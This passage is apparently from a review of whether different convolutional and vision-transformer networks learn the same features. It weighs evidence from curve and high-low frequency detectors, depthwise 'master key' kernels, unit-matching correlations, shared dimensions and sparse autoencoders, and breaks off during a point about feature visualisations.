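Activation maximisation produces pictures of curves for these units, and the photographs that excite them most also show curves. Olah and colleagues also ran tests that do not rely on either. They showed the units artificial curves with varying orientation, curvature and background, and each unit responded only near its expected orientation. The units did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When the researchers rotated photographs that excited one unit, that unit gradually stopped responding and the next one in the family started, with the ten units together covering all orientations.

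The weights are consistent with this description. A curve detector receives positive weights from earlier, simpler curve detectors of the same orientation, and these weights lie along the shape of the curve, so the unit responds to a short piece of curve at each point. Earlier detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit it. Units in the next layer use the curve detectors to build circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a small network by hand to match this account. Its units responded to artificial curves much as the learned detectors do, across a range of radii and orientations.

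All of that concerns one network. For other networks, Olah and colleagues show examples of curve detectors from AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also report seeing a couple of low-level features, including curves, in InceptionV3, in networks trained on the scene dataset Places365, and in plain convolutional networks that they trained from scratch. They give no measure of how similar the units are. Distill, the online journal that published the work, announced three articles on curve detectors, but its contents page lists only two, and neither compares networks.

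*Naturally Occurring Equivariance* describes a further test that came close to a prediction. The researchers trained a network with half of its units forced to come in 16 rotated copies. By their own account, its accuracy was abysmal because they had not tried to tune it, but it still learned recognisable counterparts of InceptionV1's curve detectors, boundary detectors and detectors of parted fur. The design guaranteed the rotated copies but did not specify curves or fur. The researchers again identified the counterparts by looking at pictures.

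### High-low frequency detectors

The second example, high-low frequency detectors, is in one respect more persuasive than curve detectors, which people expected because biologists had already found them in animals. Nobody had thought of high-low frequency detectors in advance, so if two networks share them, the resemblance is harder to attribute to wishful thinking. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen of these units in InceptionV1. They respond to fine detail on one side and smooth, slowly changing brightness on the other, such as a hummingbird's feathers against a blurred background or the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen.

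The tests in InceptionV1 resemble those for curves. The researchers generated images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, varying the orientation and the ratio of the two frequencies. Plotting a unit's response against either property gives a tuning curve, a standard tool in neuroscience. Each unit responded most strongly to a limited range of orientations, and together the units covered all 360 degrees.

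To see how the network builds these units, the researchers factorised the incoming weights, approximating them as a few groups of earlier units, each with its own spatial pattern. They found two groups, one responding to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, both almost regardless of orientation. Further artificial images confirmed these preferences. Each detector combines the two groups with opposite signs on opposite sides. Later units mainly use the detectors to find object boundaries.

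The researchers found single units of the same kind in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. They also applied the same factorisation to some of the weights in AlexNet, a version of InceptionV3 and a version of ResNetV2-50, and again found a high-frequency group and a low-frequency group with nearly opposite spatial patterns. InceptionV1 passes its channels through a narrow layer at that point, which could have produced the two groups on its own, but they also appear in networks without that layer.

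| Evidence | Curve detectors | High-low frequency detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Visual examples | InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG19, ResNetV2-50 | InceptionV1, AlexNet, InceptionV4, ResNetV2-50 |
| Artificial images and tuning curves | InceptionV1 | InceptionV1 |
| Reading the weights | InceptionV1 | InceptionV1, AlexNet, InceptionV3, ResNetV2-50 |

The detectors also appear at similar depths, 29% to 33% of the way through each network. This measure is coarse, because AlexNet has so few layers that moving to the next one changes the figure by more than ten points. The researchers judged the resemblance itself by comparing pictures and weight patterns by eye. Running the same artificial images through all the networks and comparing the tuning curves would have been a stronger test and not especially difficult.

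### Rosetta Neurons

Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues measured responses across networks in *Rosetta Neurons* (2023). They compared eight models with different designs and training. Three were image generators, and the others had been trained to classify images, trained to match images with text, or trained without labels. The researchers fed generated images to the other models so that they had every model's activity for the same images. They resized the units' activation maps to a common size and computed the correlation between units over all images and positions. Two units matched only if each was among the other's closest counterparts. A Rosetta Neuron is a set of units linked by such matches across the models.

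This is much better evidence than a row of similar pictures. A high correlation means that two units respond in the same places in the same images, which is striking for a classifier and a generator because they perform quite different tasks. But the procedure searches for agreement, so the matches it finds are little evidence about the remaining units, some of which may have no partner. The case of fur and dogs' bodies also applies to any correlation, however carefully computed.

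### A few shapes in millions of kernels

Other researchers have compared the kernels' weights instead of their responses. In *CNN Filter DB*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) collected 1,464,797,156 filters of size 3 × 3 from 647 networks, which covered 11 tasks and 71 datasets. They trained some networks themselves on simple datasets such as CIFAR-10 and took the others from public collections. Each filter is a single two-dimensional slice of a kernel.

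Gavrikov and Keuper scaled each slice by its largest weight and applied principal component analysis, which finds the pattern that accounts for the most variation among the slices, then the one that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on up to nine. Each of the nine patterns looked much the same across most tasks, datasets and designs, but its share of the variation differed. The first pattern accounted for 40% of the variation in the whole collection, 53% in networks trained on fractals and 13% in GAN discriminators, which learn to tell generated images from real ones. Nine equally important patterns would each account for 11%, so the discriminators' slices are nearly patternless by this measure.

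They conclude that learned slices differ little across tasks, and that most of the differences come from layers that training left sparse, repetitive or random. Some of their results fit universality less well. Among image classifiers, both the first and last layers differed between networks, whereas the usual account of edge filters would suggest similar first layers. Any 3 × 3 slice can also be written as a weighted sum of nine suitable patterns, so it is more informative to compare the mixtures that networks use, and these varied.

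The patterns are much clearer in networks with depthwise separable convolutions. An ordinary layer has a separate slice for every pair of input and output channels. A depthwise separable layer has one slice for each input channel, and then mixes the resulting maps with plain numbers, known as pointwise weights:

$$\text{ordinary: } Y_i=\sum_j K_{ij} * X_j \qquad\qquad \text{separable: } Y_i=\sum_j W_{ij}\,(K_j * X_j)$$

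Here *X*ⱼ is an input channel, *Y*ᵢ is an output channel and ∗ stands for sliding the slice over the channel. With 96 input channels, 96 output channels and 7 × 7 slices, the ordinary layer has 451,584 weights and the separable one has 13,920.

In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on more than a million depthwise kernels of each size they studied. It compressed each kernel to a single number between 0 and 1. Decoding the numbers from 0 to 1 in order gave a spectrum of shapes, in which the researchers labelled ten clusters by hand. The most common shape was a difference of Gaussians, a narrow bump minus a broader one, which gives a positive centre with a negative surround or the reverse. Others resembled its derivatives, which respond to changes in one direction, and some were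 crosses. The researchers found no such order in the kernel slices of ordinary networks like VGG and ResNet.

| Network (7 × 7 kernels, ImageNet) | Kernels that fit a cluster |
|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2 Tiny | 97.3% |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 95.2% |
| HorNet Tiny | 80.7% |
| MogaNet Small | 78.9% |
| ConvMixer | 56.6% |

A kernel counted as fitting if its cosine dissimilarity to the nearest decoded shape was below 0.3. On the usual definition, that is a cosine similarity above 0.7. The threshold allows some loose matches, since at 0.7 the shape accounts for only about half (0.49) of the kernel's squared length. Still, a random kernel with 49 weights would almost never come that close. The clusters also appear at every depth of the network, but their proportions change. Crosses dominate the last layers of ConvNeXtV2 and are rare in EfficientNet, another separable design.

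### Master keys

Two papers from 2025 turn this observation into a hypothesis. In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2025) propose that depthwise kernels tend to converge to general sets, whatever the dataset, task or architecture. To test this, they trained a ConvNeXt Tiny on ImageNet's man-made objects, copied its depthwise kernels into a new network, froze them, and trained everything else on natural objects. The new network reached 86.9% accuracy, the same as a network that learned its own kernels. With the copied kernels shuffled at random across layers, it still reached 86.2%.

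Changing the network's design as well as its training data made little difference. A small ConvNeXt trained on photographs of pets reached 52.4% with frozen kernels from an earlier run on the same photographs, and 55.5% with frozen kernels from a HorNet trained on pictures of food. But kernels from large datasets generally worked better than kernels from small ones, so if different networks do converge on the same kernels, those trained on little data seem to get only part of the way.

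In *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2025) reduced the set to eight. They started with 50 shapes from the autoencoder's spectrum and replaced every depthwise kernel of ConvNeXtV2 Tiny with the closest match of the form *ax* + *b*, where *x* is one of the shapes and *a* and *b* are numbers. Then they removed shapes one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal reduced accuracy least. Accuracy fell little until about eight were left. A second search around the best ten produced the final eight, several of which resemble a Gaussian, its derivatives and a difference of Gaussians.

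| Depthwise kernels, no retraining | ConvNeXtV2 Tiny | ConvNeXtV2 Huge | HorNet Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.0% | 86.3% | 82.3% |
| Eight selected shapes | 76.7% | 82.8% | 76.0% |
| Ten evenly spaced shapes | 1.0% | 2.0% | 66.3% |
| Eight random shapes | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

This is strong evidence about shape, because the search never used HorNet, yet HorNet keeps most of its accuracy with the eight shapes and almost none with random ones. Babaiee and colleagues also trained new networks with the eight shapes frozen from the start. ConvNeXtV2 Tiny reached 82.7%, compared with 82.5% for ordinary training without extra pretraining. However, good accuracy in this second test does not show that the frozen kernels were the right ones, because the rest of the network could adapt to them. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (Guth and Ménard, 2024) cites earlier work in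 which networks performed about as well as usual with their spatial kernels frozen at random values. The replacement test avoids this problem because nothing was retrained.

Guth and Ménard also found order in ordinary convolutions, where Babaiee and colleagues had seen none when inspecting single slices. Guth and Ménard trained VGG-type networks and computed, for each layer, the eigenvectors of the covariance between positions in a slice, averaged over all pairs of channels. From the second layer on, much the same set of eigenvectors appeared at every depth, for slices of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7, and for three image datasets. A slightly distorted version of the set appeared even when they trained on ImageNet with random labels, so most of its structure must come from the images and not from the task.

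Some of this agreement may be due to symmetry. In the two-pixel example, the eigenvectors were (1, 1) and (1, −1) for every value of *r* because the two positions play the same role. Larger slices have similar symmetries, so even very different collections of kernels would tend towards the same eigenvectors. Guth and Ménard report that layers differ mainly in the eigenvalues, which give the weight of each pattern.

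### The same shape can serve different functions

A kernel's spatial shape determines only part of what a unit computes. For example, two units can both apply the edge kernel (1, −1) to a red channel and a green channel but combine the results differently. One adds them, with pointwise weights 1 and 1, and the other subtracts the green result from the red, with weights 1 and −1.

| Step from left to right | Red result | Green result | Unit that adds | Unit that subtracts |
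|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow to black | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Red to green | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

Two units can have identical spatial kernels but respond to different color edges, each ignoring the edge that excites the other. In deeper layers, the channels can also differ between networks, so matching spatial kernels are even weaker evidence that two units compute the same function.

*Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) points out that the depthwise convolution is the only step in a ConvNeXt block that combines different positions. The other steps mix channels. ConvNeXtV2 Tiny has 6,624 depthwise kernels of 49 weights each, or about 325,000 of the network's 28 million weights. The hypothesis of eight universal shapes therefore concerns little more than 1% of the weights. In the shuffling experiment, kernels could change places across layers with a loss of 0.7 points. This means that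 the kernels are general, but also that a kernel's shape reveals little about what its unit detects.

In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee and colleagues repeated the transfer with the channel-mixing weights frozen and the depthwise kernels free to learn, and accuracy usually fell. On Food 101, a collection of photographs of dishes, it fell from 87.6% to 63.6% even though the frozen weights came from a network trained on the same photographs. They argue that such a drop cannot show that mixing weights are specialised, because weights from the same dataset should have suited the task perfectly. They suspect that training has trouble fitting new kernels around frozen mixing weights that had adapted to the old ones. That seems fair, but a test that fails on identical data cannot show that mixing weights are universal either, so the question remains open. Their hypothesis, as worded,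 covers only the depthwise kernels.

Guth and Ménard have a more direct answer. Mixing weights look unrelated across networks because each network has its own input channels, so one should translate between the channels first. If φ(*x*) and φ′(*x*) are the activities of corresponding layers for the same image, they look for the rotation (or reflection) *A* that brings the first as close as possible to the second:

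$$\min_{A^{\top}A=I}\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\|A\varphi(x)-\varphi'(x)\big\|^2$$

If an orthogonal matrix *A* maps the first network's channels to the second's, a unit with weights *w* in the first network corresponds to one with weights *Aw* in the second. Suppose the first network has channels *a* and *b*, and the second has (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2. A unit that computes 2*a* + 5*b* has weights 2 and 5 in the first network, and about 4.95 and −2.12 in the second. Both units compute the same function, although their weights look unrelated.

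For two networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, the leading eigenvectors of the mixing weights matched only after this translation, and those eigenvectors accounted for almost all of the performance. Between datasets, the mixing weights were also similar well beyond the first few layers, though less similar than the spatial patterns. Guth and Ménard obtained these results with a simplified design in which every network had the same frozen spatial kernels, which removed one source of difference in advance.

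This is probably the best weight-level evidence that networks share more than a few spatial shapes. Guth and Ménard ask whether the units of two networks could be samples from the same distribution, so their result is not evidence that individual kernels match, and they don't claim it is. Two random samples of a thousand people from one city will have nearly the same spread of ages and incomes, but may not have a single person in common.

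## The view that networks share groups of features but not single kernels

Guth and Ménard's comparison leaves open whether any single kernel in one network has a counterpart in the other. A more moderate position than universality is that a kernel often has none. On this view, two networks trained on the same photographs learn much the same information in corresponding layers, but each divides that information among its kernels differently. A group of kernels in one network then corresponds to a group in the other, although no individual kernels match.

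For example, suppose that one network has a unit for redness and a unit for roundness. The other has a unit that adds the two and a unit that subtracts redness from roundness, both divided by √2 to keep the responses the same size. Without the ReLU, the responses to four photographs are:

| Photograph | Red | Round | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red ball | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Red wall | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
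| Green ball | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Green wall | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

The second pair of units is the first pair rotated by 45 degrees. Every correlation between a unit on the left and a unit on the right is 0.71 or −0.71, so no unit has a good match in the other network. The two pairs still carry the same information. For example, subtracting the difference from the sum and dividing by √2 recovers redness exactly.

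### Pairing units by their responses

Li and colleagues were the first to test this on large networks. Their four networks followed AlexNet's design, except that every kernel could use all the channels of the layer before it (AlexNet had split some layers between two graphics cards). They ran the networks on ImageNet's validation photographs and recorded each unit's response at every position. The similarity of unit *i* in one network and unit *j* in the other is the correlation

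$$c_{ij}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(X_i-\mu_i)(Y_j-\nu_j)\big]}{\sigma_i\,\tau_j}$$

where *X* and *Y* are the responses, μ and ν their means, and σ and τ their standard deviations. Correlation doesn't depend on the scale of a channel, which is arbitrary, but it can miss relationships that don't follow a straight line, so Li and colleagues repeated the pairing with mutual information, which measures how much one response reveals about the other in any form. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

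There are two ways to choose partners. Best-partner matching (Li and colleagues call it semi-matching) gives each unit of the first network whichever unit of the second correlates with it most, even if another unit has already chosen it. One-to-one matching allows each unit only one partner and maximises the total correlation. Take two layers with three units each:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
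| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Best-partner matching pairs A and B with X and C with Y, for an average of 0.8. One-to-one matching pairs A with X and C with Y, which leaves B with Z at 0.2, and the average falls to 0.6. Li and colleagues found that the two methods agreed for many units in their networks, but where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often much worse. They suggest that one network might use six filters for faces where the other uses five, which would leave the sixth with an almost unrelated partner.

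Best-partner matching is the more lenient method. Khosla and Williams (2023) point out in *Soft Matching Distance* that two networks whose units are uncorrelated with each other's can both score a perfect 1 against a third, larger network that contains the units of both. Their soft matching method can split a unit's match among several partners, but every unit in both networks must receive its full share of the matching. It therefore also works for layers of unequal size.

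Even by the generous method, many of Li and colleagues' units had no partner with a correlation above 0.5:

| Layer | Kernels | Units with no partner above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% |

These figures come from one pair of the four networks. In the first layer, units' correlations with their best partners ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. Some kernels therefore do recur from one seed to another, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks share only groups. But from the third layer on, only a minority recur, even with a lenient threshold of 0.5, well below the 0.71 correlation of the mixed units in the first example.

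### Predicting one unit from several

A unit without a partner may be unique to its network, or the other network may hold the same information in several units. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues trained a layer of weights *W* to predict all the units of one network from those of the other:

$$\min_W\ \|Y-WX\|^2+\lambda\sum_{i,j}|W_{ij}|$$

The penalty, with strength λ, pushes weights to exactly zero unless they improve the prediction enough. If two networks differed only in the order of their kernels, predicting each unit would take one nonzero weight, while the red and round detectors would take two each.

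In the first layer, a model with an average of 4.7 nonzero weights per unit was a good compromise between accuracy and sparsity. In the second layer, the average was 2.5. Li and colleagues conclude that these layers mix a local code, in which single units recur, with a slightly distributed code, in which small groups of units recur.

The errors put these averages in perspective:

| Layer | No penalty | λ = 10⁻⁴ | λ = 10⁻¹ |
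|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.170 | 0.162 | 0.517 |
| conv2 | 0.372 | 0.337 | 0.514 |
| conv3 | 0.434 | 0.383 | 0.496 |
| conv4 | 0.478 | 0.423 | 0.488 |
| conv5 | 0.484 | 0.439 | 0.477 |

With the strongest penalty, the error is about 0.5 in every layer, presumably because nearly all the weights are zero and the model predicts almost nothing. The model with 4.7 units has less than half that error, 0.235, but is clearly worse than a model that could use all 96 units freely, which has an error of 0.170. The model with 2.5 units has an error of 0.392, so it fails to predict most of the second layer's activity. A few units predict a second-layer unit about as well as all 256 do, but none of these predictions is good.

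In the three deeper layers, prediction hardly worked, and Li and colleagues left them out of the later analysis "for reasons we do not yet fully understand." The representations might differ, or the fitting might have failed, which the table gives some reason to suspect. A model without a penalty can use any weights that a penalised model can, so once training has finished it should fit its training data at least as well. In conv4 its error is higher, 0.478 against 0.423. Either training stopped too early (the errors are from after 4,500 steps) or the model overfitted. A single layer of weights may also be too simple to translate between deep layers, and Li and colleagues suggest trying a model with hidden layers. The 92% of conv4 units without a partner could therefore be unique to their network, or their features could be spread over many units of the other.

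Li and colleagues also sorted the units of both networks into clusters. In the first layer, most of the smallest clusters contained one unit from each network, and some larger ones contained four from each. In the second layer, one cluster contained four units from the first network and three from the second, all responding to green objects. This is the clearest case of two networks dividing the same material among different numbers of units. But the clusters are based on correlations, and the label "green objects" is based on the photographs that activate the units most, so neither shows that the four units and the three carry exactly the same information.

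### Testing for exactly shared groups

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, made the idea of a shared group precise. They write a unit's responses to all the test inputs as one long vector *z*. A group *X* in one network and a group *Y* in the other are an exact match if every vector in each group is a weighted sum of the vectors in the other. The next layer could then get the same information from either group. An approximate match allows a leftover of up to a fraction ε of each vector's length:

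$$\text{dist}\big(z_x,\ \text{span}(z_Y)\big)\le \varepsilon\,|z_x| \quad\text{for every } x \text{ in } X$$

and the same with the networks exchanged. The red and round detectors are an exact match for the sum and difference units. Wang and colleagues call such a match simple, because it does not break up into smaller ones. To find the largest match, a program starts with all the units of both layers and keeps removing any unit that the remaining units of the other network cannot reproduce.

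Many simple matches between single units would support universality, and many between small groups would support shared groups. Wang and colleagues found hardly any of either. They trained VGG and ResNet networks from different seeds on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In most convolutional layers the largest match contained very few units, and in the deeper networks it contained almost none. The largest match was sometimes bigger in layers near the input and the output, which they attribute to the networks sharing the same input images and output labels. Even in those layers, small groups rarely matched.

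This result appears to count against shared groups as much as against shared kernels, but Wang and colleagues' test is much stricter than Li and colleagues' threshold. When two units' responses have a mean of zero and a correlation of 0.5, the best linear prediction of one from the other has an error √(1 − 0.25) ≈ 87% as long as the response itself. A pair that just passes Li and colleagues' threshold therefore matches under Wang and colleagues' test only if ε is at least 0.87.

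The test also counts each unit as either fully matched or not matched at all. Suppose that three signals *s*, *p* and *q* are uncorrelated and equally strong. One network has the units *s* + *p* and *s* − *p*, the other has *s* + *q* and *s* − *q*, and both add their two units together in the next layer. Both networks then output 2*s*. Yet neither of the first network's units is a weighted sum of the second's, because the second network's units don't contain *p*. The closest weighted sum leaves an error 71% as long as the unit itself. For any ε smaller than that, the largest match is empty, although both networks' units contain *s* and the next layer uses only *s*.

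Johnson (2019), in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*, makes this objection in general form. Johnson's numerical example seems to contain an error, but the objection still holds. Johnson's second, weaker objection is that two hidden layers should count as the same if their spaces are isomorphic, meaning that a reversible linear map takes one to the other. Any two spaces with the same number of dimensions are isomorphic, so by that standard a layer trained on faces could count as the same as one trained on traffic signs. Wang and colleagues themselves ask whether their networks really differ or whether they used the wrong measure.

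### Whether the axes of single units are special

If networks shared only the space and not the units, one might expect any rotation of a layer to work equally well. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) tested this in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*. They took a small convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, mixed the channels of one layer by a random rotation just before the ReLU, froze the result and retrained all the later layers. Accuracy fell considerably, and more so when they rotated a later layer, so the retrained layers had not fully learned to undo the rotation. When Brown and colleagues rotated and froze one layer after another, accuracy fell about as much as if they had given those layers random weights.

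The four photographs at the start of this section show why. After the ReLU, the red and round detectors still tell all four apart:

| Photograph | Red, Round | Sum, Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Red ball | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 |
| Red wall | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Green ball | 0, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| Green wall | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The rotated units respond identically to the red and green walls, so no later layer can recover the difference. Because the ReLU acts on each unit separately, the information it discards depends on which directions the units represent. Researchers call such a set of directions a privileged basis.

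However, a basis can be privileged without being unique, and Brown and colleagues found no sign that training from different seeds leads to the same basis. They measured the average correlation after the best one-to-one matching for pairs of ResNet20 networks, at up to 32 times the standard width. The correlation hardly changed with width, and at most widths it was lower for pairs of trained networks than for pairs of untrained ones.

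Averaging the weights of two wide networks often works well after the kernels of one are reordered to match the other. This may be because wide networks tolerate noise, and the other network's weights can be treated as noise, rather than because the networks are nearly reorderings of each other. Brown and colleagues show that averaging works better in wider networks even without reordering, and that a wide network is also harmed less by averaging with random weights.

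Brown and colleagues could make the bases agree more closely, though, by copying the first few blocks of a trained network into a new one, freezing them, and training the rest from a new random start. Two frozen blocks were enough to raise the correlation between the later layers considerably, both in ConvNeXt networks and in vision transformers. A good part of the disagreement between deep kernels may therefore begin in the first layers and spread from there. That makes sense, since a deep kernel depends on the channels it receives, and the shortcuts in these designs also carry the early channels forward.

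Other results give more support to the view that single units match across networks. Khosla and Williams report that what single units respond to is preserved across networks at above-chance levels, even in deep layers. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) describes convolutional networks as having strongly privileged axes, much closer to the best possible alignment than those of language models. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), single units must correspond if two networks have linearly equivalent activity in adjacent layers and neither has more units than its task requires.

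The two tables of photographs illustrate how such an argument works. The two pairs of units were equivalent before the ReLU but not after it, so requiring equivalence on both sides rules out the rotation. The weak point is the condition that there are no spare units. Networks like AlexNet and ResNet have plenty, which can serve as copies of other units or carry signals like *p* and *q* that later layers cancel. Above-chance alignment is also compatible with what Li and colleagues saw, since alignment is far above chance in a layer where a third of the units recur.

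### Dimensions that many networks share

Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, gave up on units altogether. They applied principal component analysis to the activity of each layer, which yields uncorrelated dimensions, each a weighted mixture of all the layer's channels. Then they tried to predict each dimension from another network's activity by linear regression. The universality score of a dimension *d* is the typical correlation between the predicted and the actual values:

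$$\text{Universality}_d=\text{median}_m\; r_{d,m}$$

where *m* runs over the other networks. A score near 1 means that nearly all of them contain the dimension in some form. In the example with *s*, *p* and *q*, if *s* varies a little more than the other two, the analysis separates them, and *s* scores 1 while *p* scores 0. Wang and colleagues' test would find nothing in the same two layers.

| Set of networks | Networks | Dimensions |
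|---|---|---|
| Same design and task, different seeds | 20 | 36,596 |
| Different designs, same task | 19 | 149,743 |
| Same design, different tasks | 9 | 43,132 |
| Untrained, different seeds | 20 | 9,413 |

In all three sets of trained networks, most dimensions scored near 0 and a small group scored close to 1. The pattern was much the same at every depth, whether the networks differed in seed, design or task. For the networks with different tasks, Chen and Bonner plotted photographs by their values on the 100 most universal dimensions of the second-to-last layer. People, food, animals and sports formed separate clusters. The 100 least universal dimensions showed no such clusters.

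Untrained networks had some universal dimensions too, so part of the agreement comes from the photographs and not from learning. But those dimensions mostly reflected broad changes in brightness, and they were much harder to predict from the brain activity of people looking at the same photographs. Untrained networks also have far fewer dimensions, so their units may correlate with one another because they have fewer ways to differ. This makes untrained networks a demanding baseline for Brown and colleagues' comparison.

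Chen and Bonner may have overestimated how many dimensions are idiosyncratic. They kept every component they could compute, however little of the activity it accounted for, and fitted and tested the regressions on only 872 photographs. Some dimensions with low scores may exist in other networks but account for too little activity to be predicted from so little data. A high score also doesn't require a close match. The regression could use all the sampled layers of the other network at once, and Chen and Bonner had reduced each channel's feature map to its largest value, which discards position. A universal dimension in one layer may therefore correspond to a mixture of hundreds of channels from several layers of another network. High scores are good evidence that networks share information, but very limited evidence about their kernels.

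### One dictionary for several models

Principal components are convenient for counting but often hard to interpret, because each mixes everything in the layer. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) looked instead for shared features that people can recognise. They studied the last layers of three vision transformers, not convolutional networks. The transformers were DinoV2 (trained without labels), SigLIP (trained to match images with text) and a ViT (trained to classify ImageNet).

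An ordinary sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns a layer's activity *A* into a list *Z* of mostly zero feature strengths, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activity from the list. The universal version has an encoder and a decoder for each model but only one list, with 6,144 entries. At each step, training picks one model *i* at random, encodes its activity and tries to rebuild the activity of all three models from the result:

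$$Z=\text{TopK}\big(W^{(i)}(A^{(i)}-b^{(i)})\big),\qquad \hat A^{(j)}=Z\,D^{(j)}\ \text{ for every model } j$$

TopK keeps the *K* largest values and sets the rest to zero. An entry survives training most easily if it helps describe all three models.

This makes it possible to visualise one shared feature in several models. For each model, Thasarathan and colleagues used MACO to optimise a separate image that activates the same entry of the list, which they call coordinated activation maximisation. Entries for curves, crosses, round objects and keypads produced recognisable pictures in all three models, but DinoV2's versions of the simpler patterns were much larger. For an entry that responds to brown grass, some models' pictures also contained birds. Without the shared list, one couldn't tell whether such differences came from the models or from a bad choice of features to compare.

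More than 1,000 entries were active about equally often in all three models. This doesn't show that an entry represents the same feature in each model, because it could be active on different images in each. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore counted how often an entry was active in all three models on the same image patch. The 100 or so entries that contribute most to rebuilding the activity were active in all three 50% to 80% of the time, but the average was 27% to 34%, depending on the model. Entries that were often active in all three models at once also tended to contribute more, with a correlation of 0.63 over all entries and 0.89 over those jointly active more than 1,000 times. Part of this correlation follows from how the two quantities are measured, since an entry that is rarely active can't contribute much or be active in all three models often.

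The main doubt is whether joint training discovers shared features or produces them. Thasarathan and colleagues trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on each model separately and looked for the universal features among the results. Counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match, they found 38% of the universal features for the ViT, 26% for DinoV2 and 23% for SigLIP, compared with none for random directions. A fair number of the universal features therefore appear without joint training, but most do not.

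### Clean features behind mixed units

Defenders of universality reply that correlations may be low because networks represent more features than they have units, an idea known as superposition. Each unit must then respond to several features, and networks trained from different seeds will mix them differently. On this account, every network has the same features, but comparing individual units hides this.

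Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculate how much mixing features lowers the correlations between units. If a unit in one network responds to a single feature and a unit in the other mixes *n* uncorrelated features equally, their correlation is at most 1/√*n*, which is 0.71 for two features, 0.58 for three and 0.5 for four. A unit that mixes five features would therefore have no match above Li and colleagues' correlation threshold, even in a network with a perfect detector for each feature. The best correlations are also 0.5 if one network has units that mix features 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, while the other has units that mix 2 with 3 and 4 with 5.

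Measures that compare whole layers have the same problem. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, show that if two networks encode the same *n* features in *m* units using unrelated random mixtures, two standard similarity scores are about *m*/*n* when *m* is much smaller than *n*. With 1,000 features and 100 units, the networks would score roughly 0.1. They can even score lower than two networks that share only some features but have more units.

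This establishes that networks can have identical features despite low correlations, but not that real networks do. Longon and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet50 networks and pairs of vision transformers from different seeds, fitted a separate sparse autoencoder to each network, and compared the resulting features by soft matching. If superposition hides the agreement, the features should match better than the units do. They did in both transformer layers tested and in a deep layer of ResNet50, but they matched worse in a middle layer of ResNet50. Longon and colleagues suggest that middle layers have simpler features that need less separating, so the autoencoder's errors outweigh its benefits. If so, superposition doesn't explain the poor matches between single units in that layer. The researchers also note that the autoencoders might construct new features instead of recovering the networks'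 own.

Liu and colleagues' own test on real models, which compared the transformers DINO and CLIP, is less convincing. In most cases, features predicted the other model's activity better than units did. But the two autoencoders that extracted the features had been trained together, each partly to rebuild the other model's activity, which gave the features an advantage.

Sparse autoencoders also do not reliably find the same features even in one network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained them from different seeds on the same activity of the language model Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features recurred, though the share was higher for smaller models. If two runs on identical activity disagree this much, a low overlap between networks is weak evidence that their features differ. But the disagreement also makes it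 harder to argue that there is one true set of clean features for the networks to share.

Even if the reply is right, it defends universality only in the loose form that Olah and colleagues gave it, which counts mixtures of units as features. If two networks mix the same features differently, a kernel in one usually has no single counterpart in the other, as the view of shared groups holds. The remaining dispute is whether the shared space contains particular directions that every network learns, or whether many sets of directions would work equally well.

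## The view that a picture cannot show what a kernel computes

Supporters of the two views above disagree about what networks share, but both often identify a unit by looking at a picture of it. For example, curve detectors in different networks count as counterparts mainly because their pictures look alike. Geirhos and colleagues object to inferring a unit's function from its picture, because the picture shows only where the unit's response peaks.

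### Two functions with one picture

Take images of two pixels, *x* and *y*, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and two units that compute

$$f(x,y)=0.75x+0.25y,\qquad g(x,y)=0.25x+0.75y$$

| Pixels (*x*, *y*) | Response of *f* | Response of *g* |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1) | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Both units respond most to two white pixels and least to two black ones, and they have the same highest and lowest responses, so their pictures are identical. Yet *f* responds three times as strongly as *g* when only the left pixel is white. The best guess of the response to (1, 0) from the pictures is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.25 for both units.

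One such pair is enough to make a visualisation method *m* unreliable, as Geirhos and colleagues define the word:

$$\exists\, u,v:\quad m(u)=m(v)\ \text{ and }\ u\not\sim v$$

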